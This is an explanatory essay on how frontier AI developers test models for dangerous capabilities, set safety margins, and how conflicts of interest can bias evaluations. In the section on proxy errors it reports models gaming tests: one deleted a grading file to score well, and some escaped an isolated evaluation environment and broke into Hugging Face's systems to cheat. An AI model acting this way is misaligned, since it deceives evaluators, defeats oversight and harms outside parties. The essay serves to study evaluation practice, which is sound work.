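# Independent evaluation and safety margins in testing AI models for dangerous capabilities

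## How a capability test becomes a decision, and how it can go wrong

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or a model's ability to carry out AI research by itself. The companies that build the most capable models, usually called frontier models, run the tests before release and often during training. The results help determine which protections a model gets, who may use it, and whether it is released.

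Capability tests affect decisions because companies have made promises that depend on the results. Developers make these promises in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies linking capability thresholds to safeguards and release decisions. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which the developer has said a model needs stronger safeguards. METR, a research nonprofit in California, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by the end of 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these policies, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes, so the thresholds are no longer a purely private matter.

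Most thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. One of Anthropic's, in the version that METR compared, is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes to it. A model needs safeguards before release if it reaches the High level, and also during development if it reaches the Critical level.

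A more direct approach would be to cap the risk itself. Under American aviation rules, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds, but they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base decisions on. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. Those decisions then depend heavily on whether the test measures the capability correctly.

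### One evaluation from start to finish

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a convenient case because the company published its reasoning at several stages. (It is the company's own account, of course, and the company had a model to sell.)

An evaluation starts from a threat scenario, a description of who might do what harm with the model's help. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting one step earlier, with the decision the test is supposed to inform. It uses the decision and the scenario to identify the capability that would make the critical difference to an attacker, and then the level at which that capability becomes dangerous. For Astra, the worry was attacks on well-defended computer systems, either by people using the model or by the model acting without authority. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model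 meets the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems with no human help, or devise and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Evaluators cannot test for dangerous capabilities by letting a model attack a real power grid, so they use a proxy task, which is a safe, measurable task that stands in for the harmful one. For Astra, one proxy was ExploitBench, a set of exercises that require a model to build working exploits from known flaws. In biology, the proxy may be a written laboratory protocol or lab work with harmless materials, and evaluators often measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

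The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. A model with good safety training will refuse dangerous requests, so it will look harmless on a naive test. Developers therefore sometimes keep a version with weakened refusals only for testing, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test brings out and the ability a determined user could bring out. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include an intention to elicit full capability. OpenAI's published Astra results came from a version with the access the company plans to give defensive security users, not from the default product.

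Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but a perfect score shows only the minimum a model can do. Such a test is saturated, meaning that models score so high that it can no longer tell them apart or put an upper limit on their ability. OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, the possibility that Astra's training data might have included the answers. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Under the direction of experts, it then broke both a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

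OpenAI compared these results with its threshold in two steps. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. This is a precautionary classification, which treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold because the evidence cannot rule it out. On 1 September, with more evidence, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Its announcement doesn't give a score at which a model becomes Critical, or define how many systems count as "many". The final comparison was therefore a judgement, though not a difficult one in this case. Gekker and colleagues want developers to settle such ambiguities when they design a test, because a dispute over what a threshold means does much more damage once the results are in.

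In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls. OpenAI reported that by September it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. It also reported that Astra, after training, refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, along with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A developer can also release a model while limiting who may use it. At first, only a small group of testers had access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a later model, in November, that OpenAI offered only to vetted customers.

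Few models are tested this thoroughly. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that begins with automated comparisons against older models, which take days and are often enough for a model well behind the frontier. If a model might be near a threshold, developers test it on specific bottlenecks, the missing skills that now stop most would-be attackers. Simulations of a whole attack are the most realistic and expensive tests, and developers cannot run them for every model.

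### Who does the testing

The main actors are these:

- Developers' own safety teams run tests inside the company, in most cases separately from the teams that build the models.
- METR measures how much models can do without human help, especially in software and AI research.
- Apollo Research, which began in London, tests whether models deceive their developers or covertly pursue goals of their own.
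- SecureBio, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, builds tests of knowledge that matters for biological weapons.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models for cyber, biological and other severe risks.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, is its nearest American counterpart.

Commercial firms do some of this work too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the firm's own cyber tests, in which the model found and exploited a memory flaw in a widely used open-source database.

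An evaluator is independent if the developer does not control its pay, selection, methods or conclusions. Outside evaluators meet this standard to differing degrees. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator whose access to a developer's systems, staff and documents is close to an employee's. An independent verification organisation would also have authority from a government, which would license or designate it to check AI systems against set criteria.

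### The decision rule

The comparison between score and threshold can take a simple form. Let M be the measured capability and T the capability threshold, on the same scale. Let m be the safety margin, the distance a developer keeps between a measured capability and the threshold to allow for error and further progress. The developer treats the threshold as crossed when

M + m ≥ T.

Gekker and colleagues imagine a decision-maker who fears sabotage by software developers working at critical infrastructure. The decision-maker sets the threshold T at the point where a model's code spreads through a network and does damage in 10% of attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in 6% of attempts, which is below the threshold. If the decision-maker adds a margin of five percentage points, the total is 11%, and they act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

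The same rule is often rearranged as M ≥ T − m. Here T − m is an alert threshold, a test score that triggers action before a model reaches the capability threshold. In the example it is 5%. Google DeepMind (2024) planned "early warning evaluations" on this principle, and its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* attached an alert threshold to them. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, similarly allowed the company to deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

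Scores can be in units other than percentages. A time horizon, for example, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured in skilled-human working time, so M, m and T would all be in hours. A precautionary classification does not need a number for m. If the test is saturated, M is only a lower bound, and the developer may reasonably decline to assume that the true figure is below T.

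### Three errors

The rule can go wrong because the people applying it have an interest in the answer. Evaluators who work for the developer, or who hope for its next contract, may stop eliciting a little early, choose the more flattering of two tests, or read an ambiguous threshold generously, all without being dishonest. Unlike ordinary error, this bias tends to push in one direction, so more runs of the same test by the same people will not average it away. A margin does not reliably correct for it either if those people also choose m. The Frontier Model Forum mentions partial remedies inside the company, such as writing down the methods in advance and keeping the testers apart from whoever makes the final decision, but everyone involved still works for the developer.

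Even a disinterested evaluator would face measurement uncertainty. Results vary between runs and prompts, a test may contain only about two dozen tasks, and the elicitation gap is hard to detect from the test itself. M also goes out of date. The Frontier Model Forum points out that users keep finding better prompts and tools, so an ability they couldn't elicit at launch may become accessible some months later. It suggests allowing for these improvements or giving test results an expiry date.

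A proxy task can also measure the wrong thing, in which case M may be quite accurate but irrelevant. Gekker and colleagues give several examples. One model was scored by comparing its answer with the contents of a file. It deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and received nearly full marks. Another produced the solution to a hacking exercise, evidently from memory, without opening the file that contained it. Some researchers have measured cyber ability with puzzles from a student competition that included maze-solving, which has little to do with cyberattacks.

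These proxies overstate what the model can do, but a test can also understate the danger. If experts pick the wrong bottleneck, a model can fail the test and still help an attacker in a way nobody examined. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a different kind of failure. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. Their scores would not have measured their ability at the assigned tasks, but the cheating showed more dangerous ability than most honest solutions would have.

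In biology, results on a proxy test can differ greatly from results in the laboratory. In one study that CSIS reports, people without expertise who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. The trial does not prove that the effect was zero, and the models are now old. Still, treating the protocol result as a measure of laboratory success would have been misleading. Adding a safety margin to the protocol score would not have revealed the problem, because the score contained no information about manual skill or equipment.

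### What each mistake costs

Let C be the capability that a determined user could get out of the model. A false negative occurs when C ≥ T but M + m < T, so the developer treats a dangerous model as safe. A false positive occurs when C < T but M + m ≥ T.

After a false negative, a developer may release a model with safeguards meant for a weaker one. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can tighten the safeguards later, but the Frontier Model Forum observes that this mostly helps with harms that build up gradually, not with a sudden catastrophe. The most dangerous capabilities can cause damage even before release, because someone may steal the model or it may act on its own during development.

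A false positive is less dramatic than a missed capability, but it can lead a developer to restrict a useful model for no good reason. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers may err on the side of testing too many models, since a missed capability has greater consequences than an extra test. This is surely right, but it is harder to weigh a missed capability against a needless restriction. The Astra safeguards give some idea of the burden a restriction can impose. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work that does not appear directly related to cybersecurity. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged the limits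 would prevent some agencies and businesses from repairing their own weaknesses while AI-assisted attacks were increasing. These burdens were justified because OpenAI had strong evidence that Astra was over the threshold, but a false positive would impose the same burdens without providing any protection.

Gekker and colleagues note that over-strict tests can also lead people to lose trust in the evaluation over time, which is serious if a later alarm is genuine. A larger m reduces false negatives but adds false positives, and only a better test can reduce both at once. The size of m should therefore depend on the relative harm of the two kinds of error.

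Separating evaluation from development protects the result from the developer's interests, but the Frontier Model Forum also advises evaluators to work closely with the teams that trained the model, because those teams know best how to bring out its abilities. An evaluator who works apart from them could be impartial and still get M wrong. Adding a margin m makes sense when M is roughly right and someone can estimate how wrong it might be. If no available test observes the dangerous capability, there is no M on the relevant scale, and it is unclear what a developer would add m to.

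## How a developer's interests can distort an evaluation

A developer usually wants a high score on a mathematics test, because high scores help sell a model. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, a low score is more convenient, since it means lighter safeguards and an earlier release. Both tests involve many decisions about method, and those decisions can change the result without anyone falsifying anything.

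Medical researchers have studied this problem for much longer than AI researchers have. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports that a large review of drug trials listed several ways a sponsor can influence a study. A sponsor can affect how researchers frame the question, design and conduct the study, and analyse the data, as well as which results they report and how favourably they describe them. AI developers have much the same opportunities to influence evaluations.

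### Where a result can shift

A developer's interests can first distort an evaluation when the developer chooses which risks to test. A developer that tests thoroughly for biological weapons and ignores some other danger can publish an honest report with nothing alarming in it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives freedom from conflicts of interest, including over which risks to examine, as one reason for having outside evaluators. The developer also chooses what to test within a single risk. The institute found that performance could vary greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

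Elicitation gives a tester with a stake in the result even more room to influence it. The institute admits that it is far from being able to claim that its methods get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could. Since nobody knows how much such an attacker could achieve, every tester has to decide at some point that they have tried hard enough, and that decision is easier when they already have the score they wanted.

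The tester must also choose which version of the model to test. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes a model without safety measures from the same model with them. Testing the model without safety measures shows what someone could do after removing or bypassing them, while testing it with them shows what an ordinary user would encounter. A company that publishes only one of these results leaves out useful information.

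Companies have used the choice of which model version to test for marketing. Meta submitted an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LM Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the answers they prefer. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Meta had tuned this version for conversational style, and it differed substantially from the model released to the public. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. The equivalent in a dangerous-capability evaluation would be to test a more cautious version than the one the company releases.

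Testers can also run several tests and report the most convenient. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the same leaderboard before it released Llama 4. If the average score is μ and the typical spread between trials is σ, the expected best score from N trials is approximately

μ + σ√(2 ln N).

For 27 trials, the formula gives a best score 2.6σ above the average. It overestimates for small N, and the exact figure for normally distributed scores is about 2.0σ. Both figures assume independent trials of equally good models, which Meta's variants were not. A developer who wants a low score can instead report the lowest of several results. Suppose five versions of a danger test are equally defensible and their results have a standard deviation of five percentage points. The lowest result will be, on average, about six points below the mean, which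 is enough to cancel the five-point safety margin in the earlier sabotage example, even though each test was sound.

A deadline can have a similar effect. The institute's most thorough tests can take several weeks, and a release date that comes sooner limits how much the evaluators can find out.

Test scores have to be interpreted. If a model completes four of the five steps in an attack, an evaluator could truthfully report either that the model cannot carry out the attack or that it can help an attacker who is able to manage the fifth step. The Frontier Model Forum lists mistakes in interpretation that outside reviewers should look for, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, or assuming that attackers will not think of simple ways around a safeguard. People make these mistakes even without a financial interest in the result, but having one makes them less likely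 to notice.

A developer's interests can still distort an evaluation at the last stage, publication. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information, and that readers can rarely tell from public reports whether someone has softened or withheld a negative finding.

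### An experiment with auditors

To show that interests bias a result, researchers need to know the true answer and change the tester's incentives while leaving everything else alone. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the best experiment of this kind in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They studied factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat over two years, working with the state's pollution regulator.

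Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules included safeguards: audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the researchers estimated a proper one cost, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

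The researchers took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
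- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the same colleges checked a sample of factories still under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 93% of airborne particle readings as within the legal limit, but the checks found that 59% were above it. Auditors had placed 73% of their particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the checks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

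The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, or 23 percentage points, but auditors still reported far too many particle readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories under the new one. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at the others. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and was concentrated among the dirtiest factories, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

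The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised the change separately. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, if nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take the higher fee and still invent them.

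For AI, the most useful finding is that the same auditors reported differently once the company they examined no longer chose and paid them, and someone repeated their measurements. An AI evaluator that hopes for another contract from a developer has a similar reason to please that developer. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

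The 80% figure should not be applied to AI, however. Many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have made up their data, which is much worse than choosing a convenient prompt. AI evaluators are also few and well known, so they have more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can improve incentives in a concentrated market, but add that recent American experience shows it is not enough without oversight.

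Measurement is a more serious difference. A second engineer could visit the same chimney with the same type of equipment and find out roughly what the first should have reported. No equivalent instrument measures an AI model's full ability, so two honest teams can get different answers, and it is unclear what "accuracy pay" would reward. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that was prepared to cut off a factory's electricity. An accurate AI evaluation will not have the same effect if the developer decides how to respond to the results.

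### Sponsored medical trials

Drug trials resemble AI evaluations more closely in that skilled researchers usually collect real data and the opportunities for bias are subtler. The main evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research. It combines 75 papers on how sponsorship relates to results. These papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

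Studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer were about 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate quality for the first figure and low quality for the second. The conclusions of sponsored studies were 0.83 times as likely as those of other studies to agree with the study's own results (0.70 to 0.98).

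Sponsored studies did at least as well as other studies on most of the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, the practice of hiding which patients receive the treatment. Cochrane concluded that the usual assessment tools could not explain the difference in results. AI evaluations could have the same problem. People may turn first to a checklist of good methods, but an evaluation could satisfy the checklist and still favour the developer.

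Unlike the Gujarat experiment, the review cannot show that money caused the difference, because nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random. Companies may fund trials of products they have good reason to think will work. The same caution applies to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, in which results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded only by industry and 80.1% of those with mixed funding.

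Animal studies of statins, a class of heart drugs, are one exception. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that research without industry money found larger benefits. Sponsored studies still reached favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28 unsponsored studies), though the difference could be due to chance.

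The larger problem is that these findings mostly concern benefits. A dangerous-capability evaluation is more like a study of a drug's side effects, because it looks for something the sponsor would rather not find. The Cochrane review had only four papers on harms, and their evidence was of very low quality. The ratio for favourable results on harms was 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93. The true ratio could be well below one, which would mean that sponsored studies report more harm, or it could be nearly three. The review therefore supports the claim that sponsored studies report a product's benefits more favourably, but it provides almost no evidence on whether sponsors play down its dangers.

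### Developers and outsiders on the same AI model

There is little direct evidence from AI, partly because two parties seldom report results for the same model on the same test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 public results and found that 98.2% of the model and test combinations had results from only one party. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download, and only eight included any evaluation by a third party.

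The best-known disagreement is over how OpenAI's o3 scored on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI claimed 25% when it announced the model in December 2024. Epoch AI tested the public version the following April and got about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

The two scores may differ for innocent reasons. OpenAI's chief research officer had said that the higher score came from "aggressive" settings, which let the model use a great deal of computation on each question. According to BusinessGhana, Epoch AI said that the problems may also have differed, since one version of the test had 180 and another 290. The public o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI had first shown. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier model, said that OpenAI had tuned the public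 one for chat and that every released version used less computation. OpenAI's announcement may have led customers to expect too much, but the difference between the scores does not show that OpenAI misreported its own test.

Scores for a smaller model, o3-mini, differed similarly. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, compares OpenAI's score of 32% with Epoch AI's 11%. OpenAI prompted the model to use a Python tool, whereas Epoch AI used its own scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a problem in repeated steps. This comparison is more informative about elicitation than the o3 one, because both parties used o3-mini on its high setting and the scores still differed by a factor of about three.

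Epoch AI was not fully independent of OpenAI in either case. It acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and paid for 300 of the problems. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and the contributing mathematicians did not learn of this until the day OpenAI announced o3's score. This was a poor arrangement, but it evidently didn't stop Epoch AI from publishing a figure less than half of OpenAI's.

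Developers' scores and outside results agreed closely on another test, GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Epoch AI compared published scores with its own results for one model from each of eight companies and found no statistically significant differences. The table below gives seven of these comparisons alongside the two FrontierMath results. It omits the eighth because that published score came from an outside evaluator.

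| Model | Test | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | FrontierMath | 25% | about 10% |
| o3-mini (high) | FrontierMath | 32% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | GPQA Diamond | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | GPQA Diamond | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | GPQA Diamond | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4 | GPQA Diamond | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPQA Diamond | 86.4% | 84.8% |
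| Qwen 3 | GPQA Diamond | 71.1% | 70.7% |

Six of the seven developers reported a higher GPQA score than Epoch AI did, but the average difference was about one percentage point, smaller than Epoch AI's standard errors of two to three points, so any inflation was small. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites research in which third-party scores were often substantially lower than developers' own.

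A plausible reason for the contrast between the two tests is that FrontierMath leaves more to the tester's discretion. GPQA consists of short questions with fixed answers, while a FrontierMath score can depend heavily on the tools and computation the model is given. The same is true of many dangerous-capability evaluations, especially those that involve a long cyberattack, so the close agreement on GPQA is only limited reassurance about them.

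In the few cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, Reuel and colleagues found that the scores diverged by more than their 5% threshold 51.9% of the time. The organisations may have used different settings, so this disagreement doesn't prove bias. Readers often cannot check whether the settings differed. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developers supplied none of the basic information needed to reproduce it, and the outsiders supplied only 16.6% of it.

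All the pairs in the table concern abilities that companies like to advertise. They show how much a legitimate choice of method can change a score, but not how developers behave when they would prefer a low one. Suppose FrontierMath measured a dangerous capability and the threshold was 30%. o3-mini would have crossed it with OpenAI's method but stayed below it with Epoch AI's, even after adding a safety margin of ten percentage points to Epoch AI's score. The outside evaluator, rather than the developer, would have given false reassurance, because its method elicited less of the model's ability.

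### The case for the developer's own testers

The best argument for leaving much of the work to developers is that their internal teams know the systems so well. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can complement internal work but not replace it. The Forum is an association of developers and has an obvious interest in saying so, but the o3-mini result suggests that it has a point. Outsiders also often have less access. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* found that outsiders mostly test models with the safety measures already in place.

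Outside evaluators can also have an interest in the results. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives the example of Scale AI, which ranks models from OpenAI and Cohere and has both companies as customers. An evaluator that sells training data to a developer has a reason to design tests on which that developer does well. It is uncertain how much such ties matter. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulated a market in which the evaluator became a business funded partly by fees, but there were too few runs to establish an effect.

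Separating evaluators from the business side may also help within a single company. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of a credit rating agency, where an internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. A developer could reasonably hope for a similar benefit from testers who have no part in the release decision, although rating debt is different from testing AI models and the study covered only one agency.

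A developer also has selfish reasons to find a danger before anyone else does. The Hugging Face break-in left OpenAI with expensive new monitoring, and its later decision to classify Astra as Critical is not what one would expect from a company that always reads ambiguous evidence in its own favour. (A reputation for alarming cyber ability may attract some customers, so the decision was perhaps not entirely against its interests.)

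These incentives are weaker than the public's. Let D be the cost of delaying a model, p the probability that releasing it now leads to a disaster that the delay would prevent, L the developer's own loss from that disaster, and H the total harm to everyone. A developer that considers only its own losses will delay if pL > D. If delay costs society the same amount, society should want it if pH > D. With invented figures of $1 billion for D, $50 billion for L and $1 trillion for H, the developer would delay only if p were above 2%, while the public would want a delay if p were above 0.1%. A company can lose no more than it is worth, so the gap between L and H will be widest for the largest disasters, which dangerous-capability evaluations are supposed to prevent.

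## Who evaluates, who chooses them and who pays

The more independent an evaluator is of the developer, the less the result should depend on what the developer stands to lose. But an evaluator can be independent in some ways and not others. An outside firm may need the developer's next contract, and a charity that takes no money from the developer may still need its permission to test its models. The table compares eight arrangements, starting with the one closest to the developer.

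| Evaluator | Who selects it | Who pays | Expertise | Who can act on its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | The developer's managers | Developer | Detailed knowledge of the model and its training | The team and its managers |
| Internal safety team | The developer's executives | Developer | Detailed knowledge of the model, plus the relevant threats | Executives |
| Internal audit or board committee | The developer's board | Developer | Company procedures and decisions, with less technical depth | The board |
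| Another developer | The two developers, by agreement | Usually the tester | Frontier models in general, but not this one's training | The model's developer |
| Paid outside firm | Developer | Developer | Specialist testing, within the access the contract allows | The model's developer |
| Unpaid nonprofit | Developer, by offering access | Donors | Specialist testing, within the access on offer | The model's developer, and the public if the nonprofit can publish |
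| Government institute | Government, usually with the developer's consent | Taxpayers | Specialist testing, sometimes with secret information about threats | The developer, and the government where it has legal powers |
| Licensed verification organisation | A public body licenses it, then the developer or a third party chooses it | Developers, directly or through a common fund | Whatever the licence requires | The developer, regulators, courts and insurers |

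Developers currently have a lot of control even over outside evaluators. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that outside evaluations typically happen because a company agreed to them or commissioned and paid for them. In both cases the company controls the terms.

### Evaluators inside the industry

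The product team knows the most about a model but also has the most to gain from releasing it, so few people would leave a dangerous-capability evaluation to that team alone. A separate safety team has much of the same technical knowledge and no launch target of its own. But it normally reports to executives who do have launch targets, and they can accept an alarming result and still release the model.

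Internal audit departments and board committees seldom run tests themselves, but they can check whether the safety team followed its own procedures and whether executives acted on what the team told them. In 2024, OpenAI gave a safety committee of its board the power to delay releases. But directors depend on staff for technical information, so they are more likely to notice a skipped test than poor elicitation. They may be most useful as readers of other people's reports. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to give their full findings to a company's board and executives, even if the public sees only a summary.

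In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings that August. The tests mostly covered misbehaviour by the models and their resistance to misuse, rather than dangerous capabilities.

A rival developer probably has more experience of elicitation than any other outsider, but it isn't neutral. It might exaggerate a competitor's problems, or be lenient because its own model will be tested next. The two companies may also share an interest in persuading legislators that the industry can regulate itself. Neither is likely to show a competitor how it trained its model, so the rival would probably have to test without that information.

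### Dependence on contracts and access

A paid outside firm has fewer reasons to help or harm a particular model, but it usually wants more work. Kalkar and colleagues compare the present market with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to assess their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many securities backed by risky mortgages received the top rating and later collapsed in value.

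The government had officially designated these rating agencies. That matters for proposals to license AI evaluators, because a licence can exclude incompetent firms but does not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient of the competent ones.

Suppose an evaluator expects to earn R from a developer in future, and an unwelcome report would raise the chance of losing that income by q. Let S be the expected cost of softening the report, including the damage to the evaluator's reputation if someone finds out. An evaluator that cared only about money would soften the report if

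qR > S.

If R were $10 million and q were 20% (both invented figures), an honest report would cost the evaluator $2 million on average. Most evaluators presumably care about more than money, but the formula helps show what different remedies do. If the developer still chooses the evaluator, a higher fee may pay for better work but also increases R. If a third party assigns the evaluator, q falls almost to zero, whatever the fee. Repeat checks on the evaluator's work increase S. The Gujarat pollution experiment used both assignment and repeat checks.

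An evaluator can also refuse fees. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. This policy removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator can't do much without access to the models. If METR could lose early access to the next model by publishing a harsh report, R is still above zero, even though the loss isn't financial.

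In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define independence to include freedom from undue influence by the developer and by whoever supplies the computers and other infrastructure. They add that an evaluator needs the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to sustain its work. Under their scheme, an evaluator controls a philanthropic grant for as long as it lasts, but only partly controls computing credits, because the company that gave them can withdraw them.

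In the twelve African AI evaluation projects classified under this scheme, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure had at most partial independence. The classification relies on public documents, and the projects mostly concerned language and local uses rather than catastrophic risks. Still, dependence on someone else's computers probably matters at least as much when the supplier is also the company being evaluated.

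### What the proposed standards require

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. It sets minimum operating conditions for an independent evaluation. According to Adan and colleagues, these include:

- Access that at least lets evaluators put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally lets them examine its internal workings.
- Enough computing power to explore unexpected results and try again.
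- Enough time for a thorough assessment.
- Control by the evaluators over the scope, methods and presentation of results.

AEF-1 also covers when people should withdraw from an evaluation and, as *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes, pay that depends on the outcome. Kalkar and colleagues endorse AEF-1's rule that people should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in it.

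The equity rule is sensible and fairly easy to check, but it covers individuals, and much of the pressure may fall on their employer. A firm that gets half its revenue from one developer has a serious conflict of interest even if none of its staff own shares in that developer. A limit on revenue from any one customer would address this, but a strict limit would be hard to meet because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator paid equally by five of them would still get 20% of its income from each.

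AEF-1 applies to individual evaluations, and Adan and colleagues point out that it assumes the evaluator has enough access to assess something. It can help a reader judge an evaluation that took place, but it gives no way to make a developer agree to one.

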